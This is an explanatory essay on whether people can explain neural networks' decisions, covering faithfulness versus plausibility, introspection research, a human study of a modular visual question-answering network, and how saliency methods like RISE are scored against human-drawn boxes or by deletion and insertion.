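# Can people explain a neural network's decisions back to us?

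## The claim that people can explain a network's decisions back to us

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of computer science that tries to give people reasons for what trained models do. Usually a program explains the model to a person, but in 2018 Kate Saenko, a computer scientist at Boston University, claimed that people can do the explaining too. She said that neural networks are extremely complex, but that researchers can still look inside them and understand how they decide, and "we can actually ask humans to explain it to us." She added that it is probably possible to teach people how machines make predictions. Her remarks appear in Boston University's *Making Artificial Intelligence Intelligible*, an article about two studies funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In one, people looked at pictures of a network's intermediate steps and predicted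 whether its answer would be right. The other left people out, because human judges are biased, and used a second program to test explanations by covering up parts of the image.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A network that labels photographs takes in a grid of numbers recording the colour of each pixel. Each artificial neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of stored weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. Each layer of neurons passes its outputs to the next, until the last layer gives a score for each possible label. Programmers write a training procedure rather than rules for recognising, say, dogs. The procedure starts from random weights and adjusts them over many labelled pictures until the network labels most of them correctly. The decision process, meaning the features and steps inside the trained model that cause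 a particular output, exists only in those weights and the arithmetic that uses them.

Anyone with a copy of the network can print every calculation behind a given label. Saenko complained that such a printout, with its millions of computations, is "not useful to a human user." Reading through a million multiplications at one a second would take eleven and a half days, and the reader still wouldn't know why the score for "dog" came out high. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) suggests that most people could work through a simple model with 20 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), but few would say the same of a model with a thousand. An explanation for people therefore has to leave nearly everything out. It may be a sentence, a rule, or a saliency map, which is a picture laid over the input to mark how much each part supposedly mattered to the output.

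Saenko's remark can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

The most modest reading is that people can infer something about the network's decision process from what researchers show them, such as pictures of intermediate steps or a batch of inputs with their outputs. A person's guess can then be checked against the model's outputs, which don't depend on the guess.

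A stronger version of the claim treats people's own explanations as the ground truth, the standard by which researchers judge other explanations. Saenko herself rejected this version. She wished for a gold-standard explanation to compare others with, but thought that people asked to supply it would "just guess how they would make that decision." She gave the example of a network that outputs "woman" whenever a photograph shows a kitchen, because most of the kitchens in its training pictures had a woman in them. The correct explanation of that output points to the kitchen, but a human judge would wrongly call it terrible, believing that the focus should be on the woman.

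People who see enough of a model may also be able to teach its rule, which means learning it and then stating it in words. Teaching requires more than inference, because someone might predict a model very well and still give a vague or false description of how it decides.

### Convincing explanations and correct ones

The kitchen example separates two qualities that are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. "Because of the kitchen" is faithful but implausible, while "because of her face" would be plausible but false. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but false. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with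 a persuasive reason that had nothing to do with the prediction.

They conclude from these definitions that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, which seriously challenges Saenko's claim. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary." Having people write down the correct answers beforehand does not help either. Those answers reflect people's ideas about what the model ought to do, but a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes.

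The remaining option is to intervene by changing part of the input or the model and observing whether the output changes. If a saliency map marks the ears as decisive, a researcher can erase the ears. If the output is still "dog", the map looks wrong. But this test assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg spell out without endorsing. If either ears or a tail is enough for "dog", erasing the ears from a picture that shows both changes nothing, even though the ears contributed to the output. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is out of reach, since any explanation that simplifies a model will differ from it on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs.

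People who cannot judge an explanation by looking at it may still be able to use it, and researchers can measure whether they do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two tests. In forward simulation, a person sees an input, usually with an explanation, and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would need to change for the model to give a different one. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) introduced a version of counterfactual simulation in which the experimenter changes the input and the person predicts the new output, and researchers now mostly use the term in this sense. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies this version to language models to test whether the reasons a model generates for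 its own answer help people predict its answer to an altered input.

Saenko's study with human participants used failure prediction, in which a person predicts only whether the model's answer will be right or wrong. This is a looser test, as an imaginary system from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. The system highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's output. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon notice that highlighted words go with correct answers, and would get better at knowing when to trust the model. But they would learn nothing about how the model works, because every highlight was random.

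Forward simulation can go wrong in a similar way. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies in which people predicted outputs for the same items that the explanations described. An explanation of an output can easily reveal the output, so a good score may only show that people found the answer in the explanation.

### What psychologists found when they asked people for reasons

An older doubt comes from psychology. People routinely explain their own decisions fluently and confidently, but Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that they often have no access to the mental processes they are describing.

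Their best-known demonstration took place in a shop. Under the guise of a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The four pairs were identical. People nonetheless chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Asked why, no one mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have played a part, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried look. (The researchers had not been looking for this. They had been trying to influence choices with smells, and failed.)

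Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by consulting a theory about what would plausibly cause it, mostly one they share with everyone around them, rather than by looking inward. The knit and sheerness of a stocking are plausible reasons for liking it, but its place on a table is not.

An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested that proposal. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The experimenters varied five facts between readers: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then reported how far each fact had influenced each rating. Because the experimenters controlled the facts, they could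 compare these reports with the real effects. The reports were nearly perfect for intelligence, with a correlation of .94 between reported and actual influence. For the other three ratings the correlations were −.31, .14 and .11, so those reports were no guide to the facts' actual influence.

Other people who never saw the file guessed how facts like these would influence such ratings. Their guesses closely matched the readers' reports on all four ratings, and were slightly more accurate than those reports on intelligence (.98). Apparently both groups had the same theory, which happened to be right about intelligence and wrong about the rest.

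Psychologists have disputed this for almost fifty years. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, discuss an objection that Smith and Miller raised to the stocking study in 1978. Shoppers look at the pairs one at a time, from left to right. If their rule is to prefer the current pair when it seems no worse than the last, and the pairs are identical, they will choose the rightmost pair. A shopper who says "quality" is then reporting the rule correctly, and position mattered only because it set the order of inspection. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and picks Thursday's. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the stocking case, similarly argues that sceptics mistake the causes of a mental process for the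 process itself. The distinction is also useful for machines, since asking what a network responds to is different from asking how its training pictures led it to respond to kitchens.

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) attributed inaccurate self-reports to how people were questioned. People can report what they are attending to while they work, so having them think aloud yields usable data. If they are asked afterwards about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer instead of remembering one.

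In the strongest recent reply, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, and then to report how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the weights people had actually used by fitting mathematical models to their choices. The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. People were less good at identifying how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent got the method entirely right, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

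I think these results weaken the general claim that people lack insight into their own decisions, at least for deliberate choices based on listed attributes. They give much less support to Saenko's claim.

Introspection reaches only one's own mind, so people have no inside view of a network. A closer comparison is with the observers in the same research, who saw all of someone else's choices and earned a bonus for working out the weights behind them. Their correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, clearly below those of the people who had made the choices. The observers also had the advantage of watching another human being choose a home. People explaining a network lack that advantage, and may well do what the observers in 1977 did and fall back on a cause that seems plausible.

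### From human reasons to machine reasons

Lipton argues that people are black boxes too. Nobody can inspect how a person decides, and the process that produces a decision may be separate from the one that produces its explanation. People explain their decisions after the fact. These explanations can be useful, but Lipton warns against building machines to satisfy the demand for them, because the machines' explanations may be plausible but misleading. Human explanations have misled in this way, as when admissions officers credited an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" for decisions that were really based on race or gender.

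Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, made the point more bluntly at an event in Sydney in 2017. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* quotes him as saying that "when you ask a human you're not really getting at the decision process." He said people decide first and produce an explanation when asked, and that explanation may not be the true one. He thought machine learning might work the same way, with engineers training one system to give answers and another to explain them. He proposed checking outputs. A bank may tell a rejected applicant that the collateral was too small when the real reason was skin colour. That explanation alone cannot settle which it was, but such a bias can show up across a large number of decisions.

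Peng (2017), in *The Machines Learn But We Don't*, replied to Norvig by asking why nobody uses the second model instead, if it is easier to understand and can account for the first one's outputs. Peng also noted that societies have ways of holding people accountable for decisions they explain badly, but no agreed way of doing so for machines. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point to Norvig's in 2018 when he noted that people cannot say exactly how they recognise the digit 2. In *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn't excuse an uninterpretable model*, the statistics blogger Jessica discusses the response of her colleague Keith, who argues that a prediction model is an abstraction people built, and that people can understand abstractions even if they cannot understand brains. Jessica is only partly persuaded, because understanding a single artificial neuron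 is easy but may not help explain the behaviour of the whole network.

Still, a network's decisions are easier to test than a person's. A researcher can run the same network on the same picture a thousand times, changing one thing each time, which a psychologist cannot do with a shopper.

### A network that labels white things as dogs

Saenko mentioned in passing that a network which seems to recognise dogs by their ears, tail and fur might have learned that all white objects are dogs. The invented numbers below illustrate how such a network would affect a test of understanding. The network outputs "dog" whenever the main object in the picture is white, and "not dog" otherwise. A person watching it believes that it detects ears and a tail specific to dogs, and predicts its outputs accordingly.

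| Pictures | Number | Network's output | Person's prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| White dogs | 45 | dog | dog | 45 |
| Dark dogs | 5 | not dog | dog | 0 |
| White objects that are not dogs | 5 | dog | not dog | 0 |
| Dark objects that are not dogs | 45 | not dog | not dog | 45 |

The person predicts 90 of 100 outputs correctly but is wrong about how the network works. On a new test of only white cats and black dogs, the same person scores zero, because the network outputs "dog" for every cat and "not dog" for every dog, and the person predicts the reverse.

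The person scored 90 because the network labels 90 of the 100 pictures correctly and the person predicted the correct label every time. Someone could have scored the same by answering "is this a dog?" without thinking about the network at all. A forward simulation score therefore means little until we know what score people would get by always giving the correct label.

Feedback is of limited help. Someone who sees ten pictures drawn at random in these proportions, along with the network's outputs, has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of seeing none on which the two rules disagree. A counterfactual test, such as recolouring one white dog black, is much quicker. Someone who thinks the network relies on ears and a tail predicts "dog" for the new picture, but the network outputs "not dog".

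Accurate prediction on ordinary inputs does not identify the network's rule, because different rules can give the same outputs on those inputs. Suppose the network detects white objects, and the bright photographs in a collection of 100 are exactly the ones that contain them. A person who thought the network measured overall brightness would predict all 100 outputs correctly, and the mistake would show only on a different kind of photograph, such as one of a white dog at night. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Whether or not this holds across all possible inputs, it does not hold for a sample of 100 photographs.

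Lipton describes a real case with the same structure. Researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A doctor predicting the model's outputs from medical common sense would expect asthma to raise the risk, and so would be wrong about these patients but could still predict well for everyone else. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would lose the treatment that had lowered their risk.

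## People watch a network answer questions about images and predict its failures

Saenko's study with human participants is *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018). Hu and colleagues built a network that answers questions about pictures in a series of named steps. They showed people these steps and asked how clear the steps were and whether the network was about to get the answer wrong. Other researchers had often called such networks interpretable, but Hu and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked with people.

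The pictures and questions came from a collection that Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues introduced in *CLEVR* (2016). Each picture is a computer-generated scene of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. A program also generated the questions. Some take several steps to answer, such as whether a scene contains equal numbers of large things and metal spheres. (The name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Johnson and colleagues designed the questions to make similar tricks harder for models.)

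### How the network splits a question into steps

The Stack Neural Module Network consists of nine kinds of module and a controller that selects which modules to use when. Most modules produce an attention map, a grid of numbers that are high in the parts of the picture the module has selected. Find selects whatever matches certain words of the question. Transform takes an existing map and selects something related to it, such as the things to its left. Filter narrows an existing map by running Find with new words and keeping the lower of the two maps' numbers at each place. Answer turns one map into a score for every possible answer, and Compare does the same with two maps.

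One question mentions a small grey block and asks "are there any spheres to the left of it?" Hu and colleagues show the network going through five steps:

1. Find selects the small grey block.
2. Transform selects the area to the left of the block.
3. Filter keeps the spheres in that area.
4. Filter runs a second time, although a person would probably think the question needs it only once.
5. Answer gives "yes" the highest score.

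The modules pass maps to one another through a memory stack. Each module takes the maps it needs off the top and puts its result on top. In the example, the stack never holds more than one map. To compare large things with metal spheres, the network can run Find twice, which leaves two maps on the stack, and then run Compare, which takes both.

At each step, the controller gives every module a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. All the modules run, and the network averages their results in proportion to the weights. If Find had a weight of 0.9 and Transform 0.1, Find's result would count nine times as much as Transform's. The controller also weights the words of the question, which is how Find looks for a grey block at one step and Filter looks for spheres at another.

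These soft weights make the network easier to train because training works by small adjustments, and a weight can change slightly but an all-or-nothing choice can't. An earlier modular network, N2NMN, made all-or-nothing choices and relied on expert layouts, which are ready-made sequences of modules supplied with the training questions. Without expert layouts, N2NMN's accuracy fell from 83.7 to 69.0 per cent, while the new network's fell only from 96.5 to 93.0 per cent.

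### What people saw and how well they did

At each step the display showed the most heavily weighted module and question words, and the resulting map laid over the picture. It left out the other modules, which usually made little difference. On average the top module had over 98 per cent of the weight in the version trained without expert layouts, and over 99.99 per cent in the version trained with them. But when Hu and colleagues forced the trained network to use only the top module, accuracy fell to 90.0 per cent without expert layouts and 94.8 per cent with them. So for at least a few questions in every hundred, the answer depended on modules that the display did not show.

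The evaluators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who earned 50 cents per example. In the first test, they saw 200 examples from each model, including its answers, and rated how clearly they understood what it was doing, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). The second test used 100 questions that the model had answered correctly and 100 that it had got wrong, again for each model. The evaluators did not see the model's answers and had to predict whether each one was correct. This is failure prediction in the sense used here, though the paper calls it forward prediction.

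Both tests also included a rival network called MAC. It works through 12 steps, each with a map and weighted words, but it uses the same general-purpose unit at every step, so there are no module names to display.

| Model | Clarity (out of 4) | Failure prediction (chance is 50%) | 95% interval | Model's accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stack network, with expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% | 47.6–61.4% | 96.5% |
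| Stack network, without expert layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% | 55.8–69.2% | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% | 49.6–63.4% | 98.9% |

People rated the version with expert layouts clearest but were worst at predicting its failures. Hu and colleagues suspect that this version learned to imitate the layouts in its training data, producing an intuitive sequence of modules that "may not actually be how it is solving the problem." The other version had no layouts to imitate, so its sequence may better reflect how it reaches the answer. If so, expert layouts made the explanation more plausible but less faithful, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms.

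That is a reasonable guess, but the study did not test it, and there may be a more mundane explanation for the result. The 100 failures used for each model were that model's own mistakes. The version with expert layouts gets 3.5 per cent of questions wrong and the other version gets 7 per cent wrong, so the more accurate one may fail mainly on harder questions, where people also find it harder to spot a mistake.

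The difference in clarity between the two versions is also small, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. The comparison with MAC is more informative, because people rated the version with expert layouts a full point clearer than MAC but predicted its failures no better than MAC's (54.5 per cent, against 56.5 for MAC). Some of that point may come from the display, since MAC's twelve unlabelled steps are more tiring to follow than a few labelled ones.

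The version whose failures people predicted best got more than six times as many questions wrong as MAC, which got 1.1 per cent wrong. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign of a possible trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

### What a score better than chance can establish

Hu and colleagues reasoned that people who predict failures better than chance must understand something about how the model makes decisions. Only one of the three scores is clearly above chance. The intervals for MAC and for the version with expert layouts both include 50 per cent, so guessing could have produced those scores.

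All three intervals overlap, which does not by itself rule out a real difference between the two versions of the Stack network. The following calculation is this reference's own. A score of 62.5 per cent on 200 examples means 125 correct predictions, and 54.5 per cent means 109. If all the judgements are independent, the standard errors are:

- without expert layouts: √(0.625 × 0.375 / 200) = 0.034
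- with expert layouts: √(0.545 × 0.455 / 200) = 0.035
- difference between the two: √(0.034² + 0.035²) = 0.049

The observed difference of 0.080 is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. If people were equally good at predicting both versions, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. The true uncertainty may be greater, because one worker could judge many examples and those judgements would not be independent. So the study gives good evidence that people can predict the failures of one version better than chance, but only weak evidence that they predict that version better than the other.

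Even the best score would be of limited practical use. Suppose the evaluators recognised right and wrong answers equally well, and were just as accurate on 1,000 ordinary questions. The version without expert layouts would get 70 of them wrong. The evaluators would catch about 44 of those errors but would also wrongly flag about 349 of the 930 correct answers, so only about one warning in nine would be justified.

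It is also unclear what the successful evaluators understood. They could see the picture and the question, and ordinary people can answer CLEVR questions. Johnson and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers answer 5,500 of them. An evaluator could look for the small grey block, check whether the network had highlighted it, and predict a failure if the highlight was on a red cube. Some might not have needed the highlights, because they could guess that a network might fail on a long question about a crowded scene. Hu and colleagues did not include a group that saw only the picture and the question, so we don't know how much the display helped.

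To check the highlight, an evaluator needs to know that the network tends to answer wrongly when its highlight is wrong, but mostly relies on knowing how a person would answer. Someone could do this well without knowing what the network does between one map and the next, or why it highlighted the red cube.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark study, gives some idea of how well this strategy could work. It tested models that zoom in on parts of a photograph before answering. Human annotators had marked the small area containing the evidence for each answer, so the researchers could count how often a model answered correctly after zooming in on the wrong place, or incorrectly after zooming in on the right one. Both were common. On questions that required reasoning, a model called DeepEyes answered 60 per cent correctly, but in more than half of those cases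 it had not zoomed in on the evidence.

Across the six models that regularly zoomed in, someone who predicted success whenever the model had zoomed in on the right area would score between about 51 and 72 per cent on the reasoning questions. This is again this reference's own calculation from these counts, and it assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as in the 2018 test. The 62.5 per cent from 2018 falls in the middle of that range. The models and pictures are different, so this does not show that the evaluators in 2018 used this strategy, but they could have reached their score without any deeper understanding.

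### Whether readable steps are the real steps

The display can only teach people about the network's decision process if the modules do what their names suggest. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, using a similar network that classified sentences about pairs of photographs as true or false. For "all the dogs are black", the network should find all the dogs, select the black ones, and compare the two counts. The researchers gave the network the correct sequence of modules for each sentence, and experts marked what each module should select in 536 examples.

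With the most flexible counting module, the network judged 71.2 per cent of the sentences correctly. But its modules had an F1 score of only 0.11, where 1 means selecting exactly the right objects. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the network had to choose from boxes that another program had drawn. In one example, Find missed one of the dogs because it was already performing Filter's function as well as its own. In another, Find gave meaningless results for most of the objects, but the counting module still gave the correct count, three.

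Subramanian and colleagues explain that the counting module received visual information about the objects as well as the results from Find and Filter, so it could learn to do what those two modules do. The Answer module in the Stack network also receives visual information weighted by the map, so a similar problem could occur there. Subramanian and colleagues did not test that network, and nobody has shown that it has this problem.

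They raised the score to 0.47 by limiting what the counting module could see, training Find and Filter on labelled objects first, and hiding words meant for other modules, but accuracy fell to 68.7 per cent. Other modular networks have done better without such help. According to *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review of the field, the modules of a network for outlining objects in pictures mostly did the jobs they were named for, though one had become a preprocessing step.

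The experts' markings are human judgements, but here they test the claim that the model's "find dogs" module selects dogs. The module's output can prove that claim wrong. Even if the module finds every dog, the method cannot show whether the later modules use its output.

More recent research on neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logical rules, has found a clearer case of the same weakness. Suppose a system learns to read handwritten digits only from the sum of each pair, and every pair consists of a 1 and a 2. It can read each 1 as a 2 and each 2 as a 1 and still get every sum right. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that it cannot be detected from accuracy on the training task. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) gives the example of a car that must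 stop for both red lights and pedestrians. The car can confuse the two and still make every decision correctly, but the confusion becomes dangerous if someone reuses the system in an emergency vehicle that may cross red lights.

A few labels can make a large difference. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that the standard system DeepProbLog had an F1 score of 4 per cent at identifying the concepts in a task with handwritten digits. A redesigned version with one labelled example of each concept scored 96 per cent. But someone has to decide which concepts need labels. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that checking whether a set of rules prevents all shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

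*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) has a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write a readable program for each question. For true-or-false statements about pictures, the program may use only three modules: one that answers a question about a picture, one that evaluates an expression and one that returns the result. Anyone can follow such a program, but only the first module processes the picture, and it is as opaque as any other network. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) altered the reasoning steps of two models that zoom in on parts of a picture, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. They first replaced the part of the photograph that the model had zoomed in on with a different part, and left its written reasoning unchanged. On a test of small details in large photographs, accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points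 for DeepEyes and 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner, and neither change was statistically significant. When they instead inserted mistakes into the written reasoning, accuracy fell by 13.1 and 8.2 points.

The comparison can understate how much the close-ups matter, because after the swap the model still had the whole photograph and anything it had already written about the original close-up. Even so, a person who watched these models zoom in would have been wrong to assume that the final answer depended on still having the right close-up.

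Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded the models for zooming in whether or not the close-up was useful. They retrained a model with a reward for close-ups that were small and enough on their own to answer the question. Swapping the close-up then lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 3.7 points on the same test. On two other tests with very large photographs, the average drops were 0.6 and 1.7 points, and neither was significant.

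## Human-drawn boxes as the correct explanation of an image classifier

Researchers often grade a saliency map by comparing it with something a person drew. For example, someone draws a box around the cow in a photograph, and a program later checks whether the saliency map for the label "cow" highlights the inside of that box. Several large collections of photographs come with such boxes, so researchers can make the comparison cheaply and without new volunteers.

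When a human-drawn box serves as the ground truth for an explanation, it is being used for something its annotator wasn't asked to do. The person who drew a box around a cow was showing where the cow was. They never saw the network or its output, and nobody asked them why a network might output "cow".

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, the best-known comparison of this kind. An explanation method produces a map for each kind of object in a picture. If the highest point of the map falls inside a box that people drew round an object of that kind, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. The method's accuracy is the fraction of maps that score a hit, calculated for each kind of object and then averaged over the kinds.

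Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to use boxes, because they wanted to locate objects with a network that had learned only from labels. If the task is to find the zebra standing next to an elephant, the box round the zebra is the correct answer. But a box is a poor guide to what a network relies on, as one of their own examples shows. Their map for the tag "father" lay mostly over the child in the picture, and they concluded that the network's representation of "father" may be closely tied to the presence of a child. A pointing game with a box round the father would count that map as a miss, even though it is useful evidence about the network.

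*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), Saenko's second DARPA study and the one without human participants, starts from this problem. It gives the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the network outputs "car" partly because of the road, a map that highlights the road explains the output correctly but scores worse against a box drawn round the car. A network might similarly use grass to detect cows. *RISE* calls agreement with a box "merely a proxy for human explanation".

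In Saenko's kitchen case, a human judge wrongly rejects the kitchen as the reason for the output "woman". A program that checks the explanation against a human-drawn box around the woman makes the same mistake, because the kitchen is outside the box.

Real networks have behaved in a similar way to the imaginary kitchen network. In *Women also Snowboard*, which Saenko co-wrote, Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018) studied photo-captioning models that chose words such as "man" or "woman" partly from the surrounding scene. They trained a new model to give the two genders equal probability when the person was covered up, and to be confident when the person was visible. A box around the person is a reasonable standard for what such a model should rely on, but it does not describe what the older models relied on. So when a map misses the box, either the map is wrong about the network or the network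 is using something outside the box, and the pointing game cannot distinguish the two.

In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, a follow-up study of object detectors, which name and locate objects, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) state the assumption behind all scores of this type, which is that the model uses only the object itself and none of its context. They found an exception in sinks. When they averaged the maps for every sink that a detector had found, the area above the sink stood out. The people who drew the boxes had left out the tap, which the detector had apparently learned to use as a cue.

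### How RISE makes a saliency map

RISE stands for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation. It treats the network as a black box, which means that it needs only to feed in pictures and read off scores. Many other methods need access to the network's weights or intermediate results. Petsiuk and colleagues used these steps for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels:

1. Make a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden), with equal probability.
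2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending neighbouring cells so that there are no sharp edges.
3. Cut out a piece the size of the picture from a random position. This piece is the mask.
4. Multiply the picture by the mask, which turns the hidden areas black.
5. Run the network on the masked picture and record its score for the label.
6. Repeat with new masks, 8,000 times for a network called ResNet50 and 4,000 times for one called VGG16.
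7. Average all the masks, giving each one a weight equal to the score the network gave its picture.

Using a coarse 7 by 7 grid instead of hiding pixels one by one reduces the number of possible masks from 2^50,176, which is far too many to sample well, to 2^49 before the random shift. The grid also avoids scattered changes to single pixels, which can greatly change a network's score for reasons that have little to do with the objects in the picture.

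The importance of a pixel λ is then

S(λ) ≈ 1 / (E[M] × N) × Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

where I is the picture, Mᵢ is the i-th mask and Mᵢ(λ) is that mask's value at the pixel. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying picture and mask pixel by pixel, f is the network's score for the label, N is the number of masks, and E[M] is the average value of a mask, here 0.5. If every mask were purely 0 or 1, S(λ) would be the network's average score on the masked pictures in which that pixel was visible.

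A small invented case makes the formula easier to follow. A picture consists of three equal regions: grass, a cow and sky. The network's score for "cow" is the sum of 0.7 if the grass is visible, 0.1 if the cow is visible and 0.1 if the sky is visible, so the full picture scores 0.9. There are eight ways to hide or show three regions. The grass is visible in four of them, with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. These add up to 3.2, and dividing by 0.5 × 8 gives the grass an importance of 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the cow and 0.5 for the sky. The map therefore peaks on the grass, which is correct for this network. (A region that the network ignored completely would get 0.45, its average score over all eight masks, so only the differences within a map mean anything.)

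In one example from the RISE paper, ResNet50 mistakenly identified a cow in a photograph of sheep. RISE's map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training pictures contained few black sheep. The pointing game could not have scored this map, because it covers only objects that are in the picture and there was no cow to draw a box around. It therefore leaves out the mistakes that people may most want explained.

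The main drawback of RISE is that it needs thousands of runs for each picture. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) kept the random masks but replaced the weighted average with a statistical measure of how strongly the network's output depends on whether each patch is visible. This method was up to eight times faster than the best earlier black-box methods and about as faithful by the usual scores. It can also identify pairs of patches that matter only in combination, which a single map cannot show.

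### Scoring a map without a box

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores that rely on changing the image instead of on human outlines. For the deletion score, a program starts with the whole picture, removes pixels in the order given by the map, most important first, and records the network's score for the label after each step. If the map is right, the network's score should drop sharply early on. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better.

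The insertion score works in the opposite direction. The program starts with a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the sharp pixels, again starting with the most important. The network's score should rise early, so a larger area under the curve is better.

The two procedures hide pixels differently. When restoring pixels, the program uses a blurred background, because an oval patch on a plain background may lead the network to output "balloon" based on the patch's shape. Blurring makes such errors less likely. When deleting pixels, the program sets them to a constant value, because a good network can often infer what a small blurred patch contained.

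In the invented picture, suppose one map ranks the regions grass, cow, sky, and another ranks them cow, grass, sky.

| Regions removed | Network's score, grass first | Network's score, cow first |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Two | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised area (deletion score) | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of (0.9/2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0/2) / 3 = 0.25 for the map that puts grass first, and (0.9/2 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0/2) / 3 = 0.45 for the cow map. The grass map gets the better deletion score, as it should, because this network relies mostly on grass. In the pointing game, the grass map misses and the cow map hits.

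On real networks, different methods also came first on the two kinds of score. Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with Grad-CAM, LIME and a sliding window, using ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Grad-CAM uses the network's internal results to find influential areas. LIME hides random groups of neighbouring pixels and fits a simple formula to the network's scores. The sliding window covers one square of the picture at a time.

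| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.6618 |

RISE came first on both deletion and insertion, ahead of Grad-CAM, which uses information from inside the network. In the pointing game on VOC, a collection of photographs with human-drawn boxes, RISE scored 88.9 per cent with ResNet50, behind the 90.6 per cent of CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. The RISE paper gives no pointing score for Grad-CAM itself, but *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) reran the game on VOC with ResNet50 and included both methods. Grad-CAM scored 90.4 per cent and RISE 86.4. So RISE is better by deletion and insertion, but Grad-CAM is better by the boxes. The tests used different photographs, so this is not quite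 the reversal in the invented example, but it shows how much the ranking can depend on the choice of standard.

The same rerun included a method that always points at the middle of the picture, using no information about the network or the photograph. It scored 69.6 per cent on VOC, slightly above the 68.6 per cent scored by an established method called deconvolution. On COCO, a collection with smaller objects, it scored only 27.8 per cent. A pointing score of 70 per cent could therefore be worthless on one collection and excellent on another.

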